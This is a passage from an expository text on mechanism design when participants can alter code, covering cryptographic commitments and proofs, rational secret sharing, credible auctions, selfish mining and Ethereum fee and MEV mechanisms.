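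A secret that every participant's machine holds is the most dangerous arrangement. Secret's validators all shared a single master key inside their enclaves, so Chuang and colleagues could expose the whole network's confidential data by breaking one machine. They didn't even need an attestation key. If there are $M$ machines and each owner independently breaks theirs with probability $p$, the chance that the master key leaks is

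$$1 - (1-p)^M.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and 100 machines, this is about 63%.

Using more machines makes a wrong result less likely, even though it makes a leak more likely. If three independent owners run the same program and the centre investigates any disagreement, a false answer gets through only if all three have broken their machines and report the same false answer. If each owner has a $p = 1\%$ chance of breaking their machine, the chance of this is at most one in a million. Attestation is therefore more reliable for computing an auction price on several machines than for keeping the bids secret on all of them. Cryptographic proofs can also show that the price is correct, without trusted hardware.

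Hardware that participants can break may still reduce the deposits that a mechanism needs. Suppose a participant would gain 3,000 by cheating, and audits would catch the cheat half the time and confiscate a deposit $D$. Without trusted hardware, $D$ has to be at least 6,000. If the participant must also spend 1,000 on breaking a device, the condition is

$$1{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}D \;\ge\; 3{,}000,$$

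and a deposit of 4,000 is enough. If the equipment cost only 50, as for Battering RAM, the deposit would have to be 5,900, and the hardware would contribute almost nothing.

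## Cryptographic proofs of correct computation and their limits

Remote attestation relies on a chip to identify the program on a participant's machine, so it fails when the owner can break the chip. A cryptographic proof instead shows that the result is correct. Let $x$ be the inputs, which participants have already fixed, and $f$ the specified computation. A participant sends a result $y$ with a proof that $y = f(x)$, which the others can check quickly. If $y$ is wrong, anyone with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

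The participant can use an altered client, a faster algorithm or somebody else's server, because the others will accept only $f(x)$. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the first bidder's machine could then calculate $V_{N-1}$, as it could with unbreakable trusted hardware, but nobody would have to keep a list of approved clients.

The proof must show that no allocation is worth more to the other bidders than the one reported, or that the specified search ran to its end. A proof that some allocation is possible and worth 4 to the other bidders would still let the first bidder hide the one worth 7.

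### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A participant can publish a commitment to its input, which hides the input from others and prevents the participant from changing it later. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) gives a simple construction. It uses a large prime $p$ for which $q = 2p+1$ is also prime, and two numbers $g$ and $h$ drawn at random from the squares modulo $q$. To commit to a bit, the participant picks a random exponent $\rho$ and publishes $g^\rho \bmod q$ if the bit is 0, or $h^\rho \bmod q$ if it is 1. A bid of 10 is 1010 in binary, so it takes four commitments.

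Suppose $q = 23$, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and a bidder publishes 13. Both $2^7$ and $3^5$ leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so nobody can tell the bit from the number alone. The bidder opens the commitment by revealing its exponent. Someone who knew both exponents could open it either way, but could also work out which power of $g$ equals $h$. Finding that power is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a feasible method for primes hundreds of digits long, and much of the encryption on the Internet depends on this difficulty.

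A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the bidder wants to prove that it knows the exponent 5 behind 13 without revealing it. A standard method takes four steps:

1. The bidder picks a random number, say 4, and sends $3^4$, which leaves a remainder of 12.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The bidder returns 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. Exponents repeat every 11 here, so it can send 3.
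4. The checker confirms that $3^3$ and $12 \times 13^2$ leave the same remainder, which is 4.

The random 4 hides the secret exponent, 5. A bidder that didn't know the exponent could prepare for only one challenge, since correct answers to two would reveal it. It would succeed one time in 11 here, and practically never with large primes. Similar methods can prove that at least one of several statements is true without showing which one, so they can be used to compare hidden numbers.

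A sealed-bid auction could use these tools as follows:

1. Before the deadline, each bidder publishes a commitment to its bid.
2. After the deadline, each bidder privately sends its bid and exponents to the machine that calculates the result.
3. That machine announces that the first bidder wins and pays 7, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed bids give this result.
4. Everyone checks the proof.

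Even if the first bidder owns the machine that runs the auction, they see the other bids too late to change their own. The machine can't announce a price of 4, because the second bidder committed to a bid of 7. The losing bidders never learn that the winner would have paid 10.

### Committing to a hidden mechanism

The same tools let a designer hide the mechanism itself. Sellers may want this because a buyer who sees the price can sometimes work out the seller's costs. A trusted intermediary could keep the price secret but might also leak it. Canetti and colleagues give the example of Goethe, whose lawyer told the publisher his secret minimum price for the rights to a poem.

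Suppose a seller commits to a price of 9, or 1001 in binary, and the buyer then reports a value of 7. There is no sale, and the buyer should learn only that the price is above 7. A four-bit number is above 7 exactly when its first bit is 1, so the seller can simply open the commitment to that bit. If the buyer had reported 5, opening the first bit would reveal too much by ruling out prices of 6 and 7. The seller would instead prove that either the first bit is 1 or the second and third both are, without revealing which.

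For a more complicated mechanism, the designer also proves at the start that the hidden rules are incentive compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. Participants then know that honesty is their best response without knowing the rules. After they report their types, the designer proves that the outcome follows from the rules it committed to. Canetti and colleagues prove that this is possible for any mechanism, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. A designer could hide which of several well-known procedures it uses to match people to places.

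These guarantees hold whatever software the designer runs. Each participant has to trust only their own checking program. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a reputable party could write this program and independent experts could audit it. A participant who downloads an altered checker from a stranger loses the guarantees.

### What a proof costs

Canetti and colleagues say that their pricing examples, which involve only a few comparisons between small numbers, could run on the buyer's and seller's smartwatches. A large combinatorial auction might take billions of steps, so participants would want a succinct proof, which is short and takes much less time to check than repeating the calculation would.

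A short proof can cover a long calculation because the prover encodes the record of its steps as a polynomial, so that a single wrong step changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. Without this encoding, if one step in a million were wrong, a checker who looked at 100 random steps would find the error only one time in 10,000. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so a checker who picks a random point from $10^{18}$ misses the error with a probability of at most one in a trillion.

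The prover has to do this encoding on top of the calculation, so proving usually takes far more work than computing. Whether a proof is worthwhile depends on what audits would cost instead. For the job that cost the worker 6, audits and a deposit of 50 together cost 1.1, so a proof would be cheaper only if it added less than about 18% to the cost of the job. Without a deposit, audits cost 3.6, so a proof would be cheaper if it added less than 60%.

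Proofs are more worthwhile when many people need to check the same result. If 1,000 validators would otherwise each repeat a rollup's calculation, producing a single proof could take several hundred times as much work as the calculation and still reduce the total. Proofs also avoid the verifier's dilemma, since a smart contract can reject any result without a valid proof.

### Paying the most for the right answer

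A customer can do without a cryptographic proof if the participant doing the computation, the prover, cares only about its payment. In *Rational proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), the customer sets aside a budget and pays the prover an amount that depends on their exchange. The prover's average payment is highest only if the customer learns the right answer. When the question is how many cases meet some condition, the prover only has to send the number.

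The method relies on scoring rules, which people use to reward forecasters. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest average score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Suppose a customer wants to know how many of 1,000 cases meet a condition, and the true number is 300. The prover reports a fraction $q$. The customer then picks one case at random, checks it, and pays this share of the budget:

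$$1-(1-q)^2 \;\text{ if it meets the condition,}\qquad 1-q^2 \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

This is Brier's scoring rule, moved from its usual range of −2 to 0. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) points out that shifting and scaling the rule in this way leaves it strictly proper. If the true fraction is $p$, the average payment is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $q = p$. A prover that reports 0.3 receives 79% of the budget on average, one that reports 0.5 receives 75%, and one that reports 0 receives 70%. The customer has checked one case instead of 1,000.

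Small errors cost the prover very little: reporting 301 instead of 300 loses it a millionth of the budget. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) describes this as a main barrier to practical use, since an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. With a budget of \$10, a prover that checks 100 random cases and extrapolates loses about 2 cents on average, so it comes out ahead if checking the other 900 cases would cost more than that. The customer would need a budget of \$6 million to make a one-case error cost the prover \$6.

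The rule also fails if the prover cares about the answer for reasons other than the reward. The first bidder gains 3 by understating $V_{N-1}$ as 4, so it would give up any accuracy reward smaller than 3.

### Secret sharing among selfish participants

In the sealed-bid auction, one machine saw every bid. Participants can avoid this with secure multiparty computation, in which they exchange random-looking messages and jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Canetti and colleagues mention a Danish auction that used this method to allocate allowances for growing sugar beets. In many of these protocols, each participant receives a share of the answer, and the participants pool their shares to learn the answer.

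Shamir's scheme is the usual way to split a secret so that any $m$ of $n$ participants can recover it. A dealer picks a random polynomial of degree $m-1$ whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives participant $i$ the polynomial's value at $i$. For $m = 2$ the polynomial is a straight line, so any two participants can use their points to find the line and recover the secret, but one participant alone learns nothing about it.

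Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, ask whether selfish participants would pool their shares of a secret. They assume each participant's first priority is to learn the secret, and the second is for as few others as possible to learn it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs whose shares together reveal the location of a pot of gold.

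Suppose everyone must send their share simultaneously. If fewer than $m-1$ others send theirs, nobody learns the secret whatever you do. If $m$ or more others send theirs, everyone learns it whether or not you send yours. If exactly $m-1$ others do, you learn the secret either way, but keeping your share prevents the others from learning it. Withholding your share is therefore never worse for you than sending it, and is sometimes better.

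When more than $m$ people are present, the usual kind of proof would miss this problem. Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that everyone sending their share is then an equilibrium, because one person's refusal changes nothing. Halpern and Teague set a stricter standard by ruling out every strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, then repeating the process with those that remain.

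By this standard, no protocol with a known maximum length can work. Nobody sends useful information in the last round because they have nothing more to gain from the others, and the same reasoning then rules out cooperation in each earlier round. This also happens among peers who know when a broadcast will end. According to Halpern and Teague, all the standard multiparty protocols of the time had a known maximum length.

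Their solution is to hide which round is the real one. Gordon and Katz have a simpler version. In each round, the dealer hands out shares of the real secret with probability $\beta$ and otherwise shares of a dummy value. Participants can't tell which they have until they combine them. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop cooperating for good. Let $U^+$ be the value of learning the secret alone, $U$ the value when everyone learns it and $U^-$ the value when nobody does. Sending the share is better when

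$$U > \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)U^-.$$

If these values are 10, 4 and 0, $\beta$ has to be below 0.4. With $\beta = 0.25$, the participants learn the secret after four rounds on average. The dealer doesn't have to be present in every round, because the participants can use multiparty computation to produce the real and dummy shares themselves.

Halpern and Teague's own protocol for three participants is slower. Each participant's secret coin lands heads with probability $\alpha$, and they jointly compute only whether the number of heads is odd. If it is, those with heads send their shares. A participant about to send can't tell whether the other two both have heads or both have tails. With the same payoffs and $\alpha = 0.4$, cheating would succeed 31% of the time, too rarely to be worthwhile. The protocol needs about 16 attempts on average, each taking five rounds of messages.

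Both protocols require the designer to know roughly how much participants value each outcome. They also require everyone to send their shares at the same time. Gordon and Katz note that if participants can see the others' shares before sending their own, they will all wait, so nobody will send anything.

### Replacing the trusted centre

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extend these ideas to groups that cheat together. They call a set of strategies $s^*$ $k$-resilient if no member of a coalition $C$ of up to $k$ participants can gain, even if they all deviate together:

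$$u_i(s_C^*, s_{-C}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_C', s_{-C}^*) \quad\text{for every } i \in C.$$

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. They also want to tolerate participants whose preferences the designer has misjudged, such as vandals or the generous minority on Gnutella. Strategies are $t$-immune if no set $T$ of up to $t$ participants can make anyone else worse off, whatever they do:

$$u_i(s_{-T}^*, s_T') \;\ge\; u_i(s^*) \quad\text{for every } i \notin T.$$

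In a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium, up to $t$ participants can't harm the rest whatever they do, and a coalition of up to $k$ others can't gain by deviating, even with the first group's help.

Suppose a mechanism has such an equilibrium when a trusted mediator runs it. Abraham and colleagues show that $n$ participants can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, if $n$ is large enough. Some of their results also need a punishment strategy, which the others can use to leave deviators worse off than if they had complied. When the protocol uses cryptography, a participant may still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

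| Participants needed | Cryptography | Punishment strategy | Smallest group for $k=2$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | No | No | 10 |
| $n > 2k+3t$ | No | Yes | 8 |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | Yes | No | 7 |
| $n > k+2t$ | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The first bound has the further advantage that the designer doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs.

In 2007, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that the first two bounds can't be improved in general, although smaller groups can replace the mediator in some games. They also found that the result with cryptography depends on a public-key infrastructure, a trusted record of which key belongs to whom. With one, $n > k+t$ is enough, so the group in the table needs only four members. Without one, the requirement is $n > k+3t$, so the group needs six. They acknowledge that relying on this infrastructure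 moves trust from the mediator to the key records, but they think participants may find that easier to accept.

Replacing the mediator can't make the original mechanism more robust. Even with an honest centre, the second-price auction is only 1-resilient, since the second bidder can agree to bid 4 and save the first bidder 3. It isn't 1-immune, because the third bidder could bid 9 out of spite and raise the price from 7 to 9. With $k = 1$ and $t = 0$, four bidders can replace the centre without cryptography or punishments. Three bidders would need a punishment, such as cancelling the sale.

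These results assume that messages arrive within a fixed time. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) considers networks where messages may take arbitrarily long. One of its results requires $n > 3k+4t$, or at least 11 participants in the example.

### What participants can still do

A commitment to a false value is as valid as a commitment to a true one, so honesty still depends on the payment rule. For some problems, even a trusted centre couldn't make people tell the truth. Suppose three people each hold a secret bit and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. If one of them lies about their bit, the centre gives everyone the wrong answer, but the liar can flip that answer and be the only person who knows the correct one.

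Cryptography also cannot make anyone take part, as Halpern and Teague point out, or stop a bidder from committing to a bid and never revealing it. If the second bidder does this with a bid of 7, the others can either cancel the auction or continue without that bid, and continuing lowers the first bidder's price to 4. The first bidder saves 3 and could share it with the second, so a deposit of more than 3 would make this unprofitable for the two of them. But the designer has to set the deposit before knowing the bids, and an honest bidder whose connection fails before the reveal loses it too. A relay that drops a message may also prevent a valid proof from arriving before the deadline.

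If the two bidders make their agreement before the auction, the second can commit to 4, reveal its bid on time and keep its deposit, and all the proofs will be valid. Gordon and Katz describe protocols that prevent participants from signalling to each other through the protocol's own messages, but these rely on physical envelopes and ballot boxes, and the bidders could still phone each other. Cryptography can even help them collude, because the second bidder can privately open its commitment to the first, proving that it committed to 4 as agreed before it asks for its money.

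## When the party that runs the mechanism can change its code

Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction by telephone, without the commitments and proofs that would let bidders check the result. The two highest bids are 10 and 7, so the winner should pay 7. The seller's altered program adds a fake bid of 9.9 and charges the winner 9.9. The winner can't detect the fake bid, because an honest auction in which a rival bid 9.9 would look the same.

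Real auctioneers have done this. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, cite one in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite a 2017 trade newsletter reporting that some operators of online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after seeing the bids.

### Cheating with an innocent explanation

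In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. A bidder observes only its own conversation with the auctioneer, whether it won and what it paid. Let $o_i(S_0, \theta)$ be what bidder $i$ observes when the auctioneer follows strategy $S_0$, the bidders follow theirs and the types are $\theta$. Write $S_0^*$ for the strategy that follows the rules. A deviation $S_0'$ is safe if, for every bidder $i$ and all types $\theta$, there are some types $\hat\theta_{-i}$ of the others for which

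$$o_i(S_0', (\theta_i, \theta_{-i})) = o_i(S_0^*, (\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i})).$$

A deviation is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. The explanations don't have to agree with one another, so the winner can believe that somebody bid 9.9 while the bidder who came second knows that it bid 7. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

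The auctioneer can also cheat while the mechanism is running. Suppose an agent passes a seller's asking price to a buyer and earns a 10% commission. If the seller asks 100, the agent can quote 120 and keep the extra 20 if the buyer accepts, and neither the buyer nor the seller can tell.

### First-price, second-price and ascending auctions

Akbarpour and Li ask which revenue-maximising auctions are credible. Their main results cover auctions in which only the winner pays, and assume that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, which must satisfy a technical condition called regularity. To maximise revenue, each auction needs the right reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item.

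| Auction with the best reserve price | Each bidder acts only once | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No revenue-maximising auction has all three properties. Each auction in the table is the only revenue-maximising auction with its pair of properties, although for the ascending auction this requires further technical conditions.

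In a credible auction where bidders act once, the winner's payment must depend only on its own bid. If a bid of 10 sometimes won at a price of 7 and sometimes at 9.9, depending on the other bids, the auctioneer could always charge 9.9. In a first-price auction, the most the auctioneer can safely collect is the highest bid, which the rules already require. But bidders who pay what they bid will bid less than their true values.

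An ascending auction avoids this because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so the best reserve is 5, and the last rival drops out at 7. The auctioneer knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 7 and 10. It can sell at 7 or invent a rival who stays in until 8. The bidder would quit before the price reached 8 one time in three, so the auctioneer would earn 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, on average by inventing the rival, compared with 7 by selling immediately.

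The general proof uses the fact that a bidder's best response to every safe deviation is still to stay in until the price reaches their value. If a safe deviation were profitable, the auctioneer could announce it as the rules, and bidders would behave the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the original, which is impossible because the original already earns the maximum.

This argument depends on the reserve price. With no reserve, if the last rival dropped out at 2, the auctioneer could use fake bids to push the price up to 5. It would then make a sale five times in eight and earn about 3.1 on average instead of 2. The seller's own costs matter too. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) that when only the seller knows its cost for the item, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, but an ascending auction still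 is.

Ascending auctions can take many rounds, however, and an advertising auction has to finish before a web page loads. Major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions out of a desire for transparency, according to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020). The switch let winners check the price they paid but removed the incentive to bid truthfully.

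### A truthful auction in two rounds

Ferreira and Weinberg show that cryptographic commitments can make a strategyproof auction credible in two rounds if the seller can't break the cryptography. Bidders commit to their bids in the first round and reveal them in the second, and the seller forwards each commitment and bid to all the bidders.

The seller can still enter fake bidders, but has to choose their bids before seeing any real ones. If the seller then had to reveal every fake bid, those bids would only act as a reserve price, and the auction already uses the best reserve price. But some bidders may fail to reveal their bids. If the auction waited for them, anyone could block it by committing to a bid and never revealing it. If the auction restarted, the seller would already know some of the bids. Ignoring the missing bids lets the seller commit to several fake ones and reveal only those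 that turn out useful.

Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the reserve is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the seller reveals the fake bid and the buyer, who wins ties, pays 2. If the buyer bids 1, the seller hides the fake bid and collects 1. The dishonest seller therefore earns 1.5 on average.

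The remedy is to fine every bidder that doesn't reveal its bid and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the seller earns 1 from the sale and pays 1 in fines if it hides the fake bid, and it makes no sale if it reveals the bid. The seller now earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is no more than it would earn honestly. The fine has to go to the winner because a seller that fined its own fake bidder and kept the money would lose nothing. In practice, bidders would have to deposit the fine in advance with someone other than the seller.

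The size of the fine needed depends on how often bidders have extremely high values. If such values are no more common than in an exponential distribution (more precisely, if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate), a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough, however many bidders there are. For values spread evenly between 0 and 10, that fine is 5. If extremely high values are somewhat more common, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders, and the seller may still gain a little by cheating.

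For some distributions of the buyer's value, no fine deters the seller from faking bids. Suppose the value is at least $x$ with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ above 1. An honest seller earns 1 on average whatever price it sets. If the fine is 100, a dishonest seller can commit to ten fake bids, starting at 10,000 and each 100 times the one before. It reveals the ones the buyer can beat and hides the rest. Each fake bid adds about 1 to average revenue, because the buyer pays that amount with probability about one over the amount. The seller pays fines only when the buyer's value is above 10,000, so they cost at most 0.1 on average. It therefore earns about 9.8 instead of 1. A later paper, *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022), avoids this limit with a different auction, which works whenever the revenue-maximising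 price is finite.

Ferreira and Weinberg's auction is truthful only ex post, because another bidder could alter its client to reveal or withhold its bid based on everyone's commitments. But the auction works without identifying the bidders. Many protocols for replacing a trusted centre assume an honest majority, and a seller can break that assumption by creating thousands of fake bidders.

### Miners who withhold blocks

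On a blockchain, the operator changes with every block. Whoever builds the next block chooses its transactions, their order, and which earlier block it follows.

Under Bitcoin's specified program, miners build on the longest chain they know of and publish each new block immediately. For several years, people assumed this was the best strategy for anyone with less than half the network's computing power. Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that a smaller group of miners, called a pool, can earn more by temporarily keeping its blocks secret. They call this selfish mining.

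Suppose the pool finds a block and doesn't publish it. The other miners keep working on the old chain. If one of them finds a block next, the pool immediately publishes its own, and the two blocks compete. A fraction $\gamma$ of the other miners build on the pool's block and the rest build on the other miner's block, so the pool may lose its block.

If the pool finds a second block first, it is two ahead and fairly safe. It keeps mining in secret until the others have cut its lead to one, then publishes everything it still holds. Everyone switches to the pool's chain because it is longer. The blocks the others found in the meantime are "orphaned", meaning they drop out of the chain and earn nothing.

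Withholding can only reduce the number of the pool's own blocks that survive, but it destroys a larger share of everyone else's. Bitcoin regularly adjusts the difficulty of mining so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. After that adjustment, a miner's income depends on its share of the surviving blocks. For a pool with a fraction $\alpha$ of the computing power, Eyal and Sirer calculate this share as

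$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{\left[4\alpha + (1-2\alpha)\gamma\right](1-\alpha)^2 - \alpha^2}{1 - \alpha - 2\alpha^2 + \alpha^3}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, a pool with 40% of the power gets about 48% of the rewards, while one with 30% gets only about 27%. If half of the other miners side with the pool in a tie, the 30% pool gets about 33%. Selfish mining beats the specified program when

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma} < \alpha < \frac{1}{2}.$$

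The threshold is one third at $\gamma = 0$, one quarter at $\gamma = 1/2$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$. Later researchers found a slightly better strategy that lowers the threshold at $\gamma = 0$ to about 32.9%.

Bitcoin's program had miners build on whichever competing block they received first. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could therefore push $\gamma$ close to 1 by flooding the network with non-mining machines that spread its blocks faster. They proposed that miners choose at random between competing blocks, which sets $\gamma$ to 1/2. This protects against a well-connected pool but helps a poorly connected one, whose threshold falls from a third to a quarter.

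They also expected selfish mining to spread. Above the threshold, each member's income rises as the pool grows, so other miners would want to join until the pool had a majority and controlled the currency. In 2013, some Bitcoin pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power, and at times more than a third.

### Whether selfish mining happens

Bitcoin has not collapsed in the way Eyal and Sirer feared. One likely reason is that miners are paid in the currency they would be undermining. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023), in *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, explain that ordinary network delays can't account for the pattern of orphaned blocks that selfish mining leaves. Users can therefore tell that somebody is mining selfishly, even if they can't tell who, and the currency may lose value as a result. The 40% pool above increases its share of the rewards by about a fifth. If the price fell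 by more than 17%, the pool would be worse off than if it had mined honestly.

This protection is limited because Bahrani and Weinberg also design a version of the attack that users can't detect. In their model, honest miners with network delays produce orphaned blocks independently at each height of the chain. The attack produces the same pattern at a higher rate, so it looks like a slower network. It is profitable for a miner with more than 38.2% of the computing power. A miner could also bet on a fall in the currency's price before attacking, although the market's reaction would be hard to predict.

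*Twisted by the Pools* (2022) looked for selfish mining in five currencies by checking the record of who mined which blocks for miners who produced several in a row more often than chance would predict. It found signs of selfish mining, involving more miners in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash than in Bitcoin. The Monacoin findings agree with that currency's own report of an attack. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that such runs can have an innocent cause, since a miner that favours its own block in an accidental tie will also produce more consecutive blocks. They consider the evidence clearer for a different deviation, in which the mining pool F2Pool manipulated Ethereum's difficulty adjustment to earn extra rewards.

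In the best-documented case, Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, began a campaign on the privacy-focused currency Monero in August 2025. It advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) used records from Monero's users and keys that Qubic later disclosed to attribute 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, or about 23%, to Qubic. Qubic's share passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

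The campaign disrupted Monero by orphaning more blocks and longer stretches of the chain than usual, but Qubic earned no more than it would have by mining honestly. By the formula above, a miner with 23.4% of the power needs $\gamma$ above about 0.56 to profit from this strategy, so it has to win most ties. Qubic also executed the strategy badly. In at least eleven cases it mined two blocks on the same parent, when only one could survive. Monero users watched Qubic's internal traffic and, when they could, published its secret blocks themselves.

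Eyal and Sirer's model leaves out part of Qubic's possible motive. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners, and it may also have valued the publicity. A falling Monero price deters a miner much less if the miner's main interest is in another currency.

### Selling space in a block

An honest miner that publishes every block on time still decides whose transactions to include. Space is limited, so users offer fees for it, and a transaction-fee mechanism sets out which transactions the block producer should include, what each user pays and how much of that the producer keeps. The mechanism has to satisfy three separate conditions:

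- Users do best by bidding what inclusion is worth to them.
- The producer does best by including the transactions that the rules prescribe and adding no fake ones.
- The producer and a group of users can't gain by making a deal on the side.

Second-price rules fail the second condition, as they did for the seller on the telephone. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, the bids are 10, 7 and 4, and everyone pays the lowest included bid. The producer earns 12 if it is honest, but 14 if it replaces the bid of 4 with a fake bid of 7, because the two remaining users then pay 7 each. Nobody can tell from the public block that the transaction is fake.

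Since August 2021, Ethereum has charged a base fee that the protocol calculates from how full earlier blocks were. The fee rises after a block more than half full and falls after one less than half full. Ethereum destroys the base fee, and the block's producer keeps only an optional tip. A producer who adds a fake transaction therefore loses the base fee on it and doesn't raise what anyone else pays in that block.

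Destroying the fee also prevents side deals. If the base fee were 5 and the producer kept it, a user who valued inclusion at 3 could pay 5 and privately get 3 back, and both would gain. Tim Roughgarden, who analysed the rule before Ethereum adopted it, showed that it satisfies the conditions for producers and for coalitions. It satisfies the condition for users as long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee. When a jump in demand leaves too little room, users compete through tips, which work like bids in a first-price auction. His analysis considers one block at a time, so it doesn't cover a producer that leaves blocks empty to lower the base fee for later ones.

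Chung and Shi proved that when block space is limited, no useful mechanism can both make users bid truthfully and rule out profitable deals between the producer and a single user, even if it chooses transactions at random. Suppose there is room for one transaction, the base fee is 5, and two users value inclusion at 10 and 7. If the mechanism picks one of them at random, the first user can pay the producer to be picked. If it picks the higher bid, charges the winner the lower bid and destroys the payment, the producer can ignore the bid of 7. The first user then pays 5 instead of 7 and can share the saving with the producer.

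Chung and Shi show that even with unlimited space, a mechanism with both properties must pay the producer nothing from users' fees. Under a truthful rule, a user who bids slightly above their true value loses almost nothing. If the producer's income rose with that bid, the two could profit by raising it and sharing the extra income. So the producer's income can't depend on any one bid. Lowering the bids to zero one at a time must then leave that income unchanged, and since nobody pays anything when all bids are zero, the income must be zero. The proof assumes that false bids left out of the block are free. Chung and Shi found that some mechanisms become possible if such bids carry a cost.

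Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden drop a different assumption, that producers care only about fees. A producer that also trades on the blockchain may gain from putting its own trade ahead of someone else's, or from leaving a transaction out. They call such producers active and prove that no useful mechanism can be incentive compatible for both them and users. Roughly, if including a user's transaction would cost the producer 3 in lost trading profit, a truthful rule would have to charge the user exactly 3. But only the producer knows that figure, and the payment rule can depend only on the bids and the block. They take this as a reason to supplement the fee mechanism with other tools, such as separate auctions for transaction order, competition between producers, trusted hardware or cryptography.

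### Altered software for building blocks

Ethereum's block producers had already begun to auction transaction order. In 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who lock up a deposit and take turns proposing blocks, one every 12 seconds. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit a proposer can make by choosing and ordering transactions. In a "sandwich", for example, a trading bot detects a large pending purchase, buys just before it and sells just after it at the higher price.

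Finding these opportunities takes skill, so most validators leave it to specialists by adding MEV-Boost, a program developed by Flashbots, to their standard client. Specialists called builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have the validator propose theirs. Ethereum's protocol doesn't include this auction, but within a few months validators were using it for around nine in ten blocks. Unlike BitThief's users, they got the program from a known developer, and it raised their income without breaking any of Ethereum's rules.

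The auction also gave validators a reason to change when they propose blocks. The specified program proposes a block at the start of the 12-second slot, and other validators vote on it about four seconds later. Builders' bids tend to rise during those seconds because more transactions arrive, so a validator can earn more by waiting. If it waits too long, the others may not see the block in time, and it then earns nothing from the block. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues reported in 2023 that waiting would be profitable but that validators weren't yet exploiting it. Some staking companies, which run validators for customers, have since said publicly that they delay their blocks.

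MEV-Boost also relies on an intermediary, called a relay, to stop validators from stealing a builder's ideas. The relay keeps the block's contents secret until the validator has signed a promise to propose it. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, got around this protection. As BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes it, they placed eight transactions as bait for sandwich bots just before their own validator's turn. The validator then sent the relay a deliberately faulty signature. The relay didn't check it properly and released the block, but the rest of the network rejected that block as invalid. The brothers could then propose their own block, in which the bots still bought but the brothers' sales replaced the bait, and the bots' operators lost about $25 million.

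Ethereum punishes a validator that signs two blocks for the same slot. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*, the penalty in that case was 1 ether, worth about $1,800 at the time. Even the validator's whole deposit of 32 ether was worth less than $60,000. A fixed deposit can't deter cheating when the value of a single block has no upper limit.

US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy in 2024. The first trial ended in November 2025 with the jury unable to agree on a verdict. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she ruled the government had failed to prove any material misrepresentation, and that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The false signature wasn't a material misrepresentation because the relay had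 never checked the faulty fields, so they hadn't affected what it did. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) reports that the decision provides for closing the case.

The ruling covers only these charges, and the judge said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken other laws. But the prosecution had relied partly on the idea that validators owe others honest behaviour. After this decision, designers have less reason to expect fraud law to punish a validator merely for departing from the specified program.

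## When participants can commit to altered programs or retune their own agents

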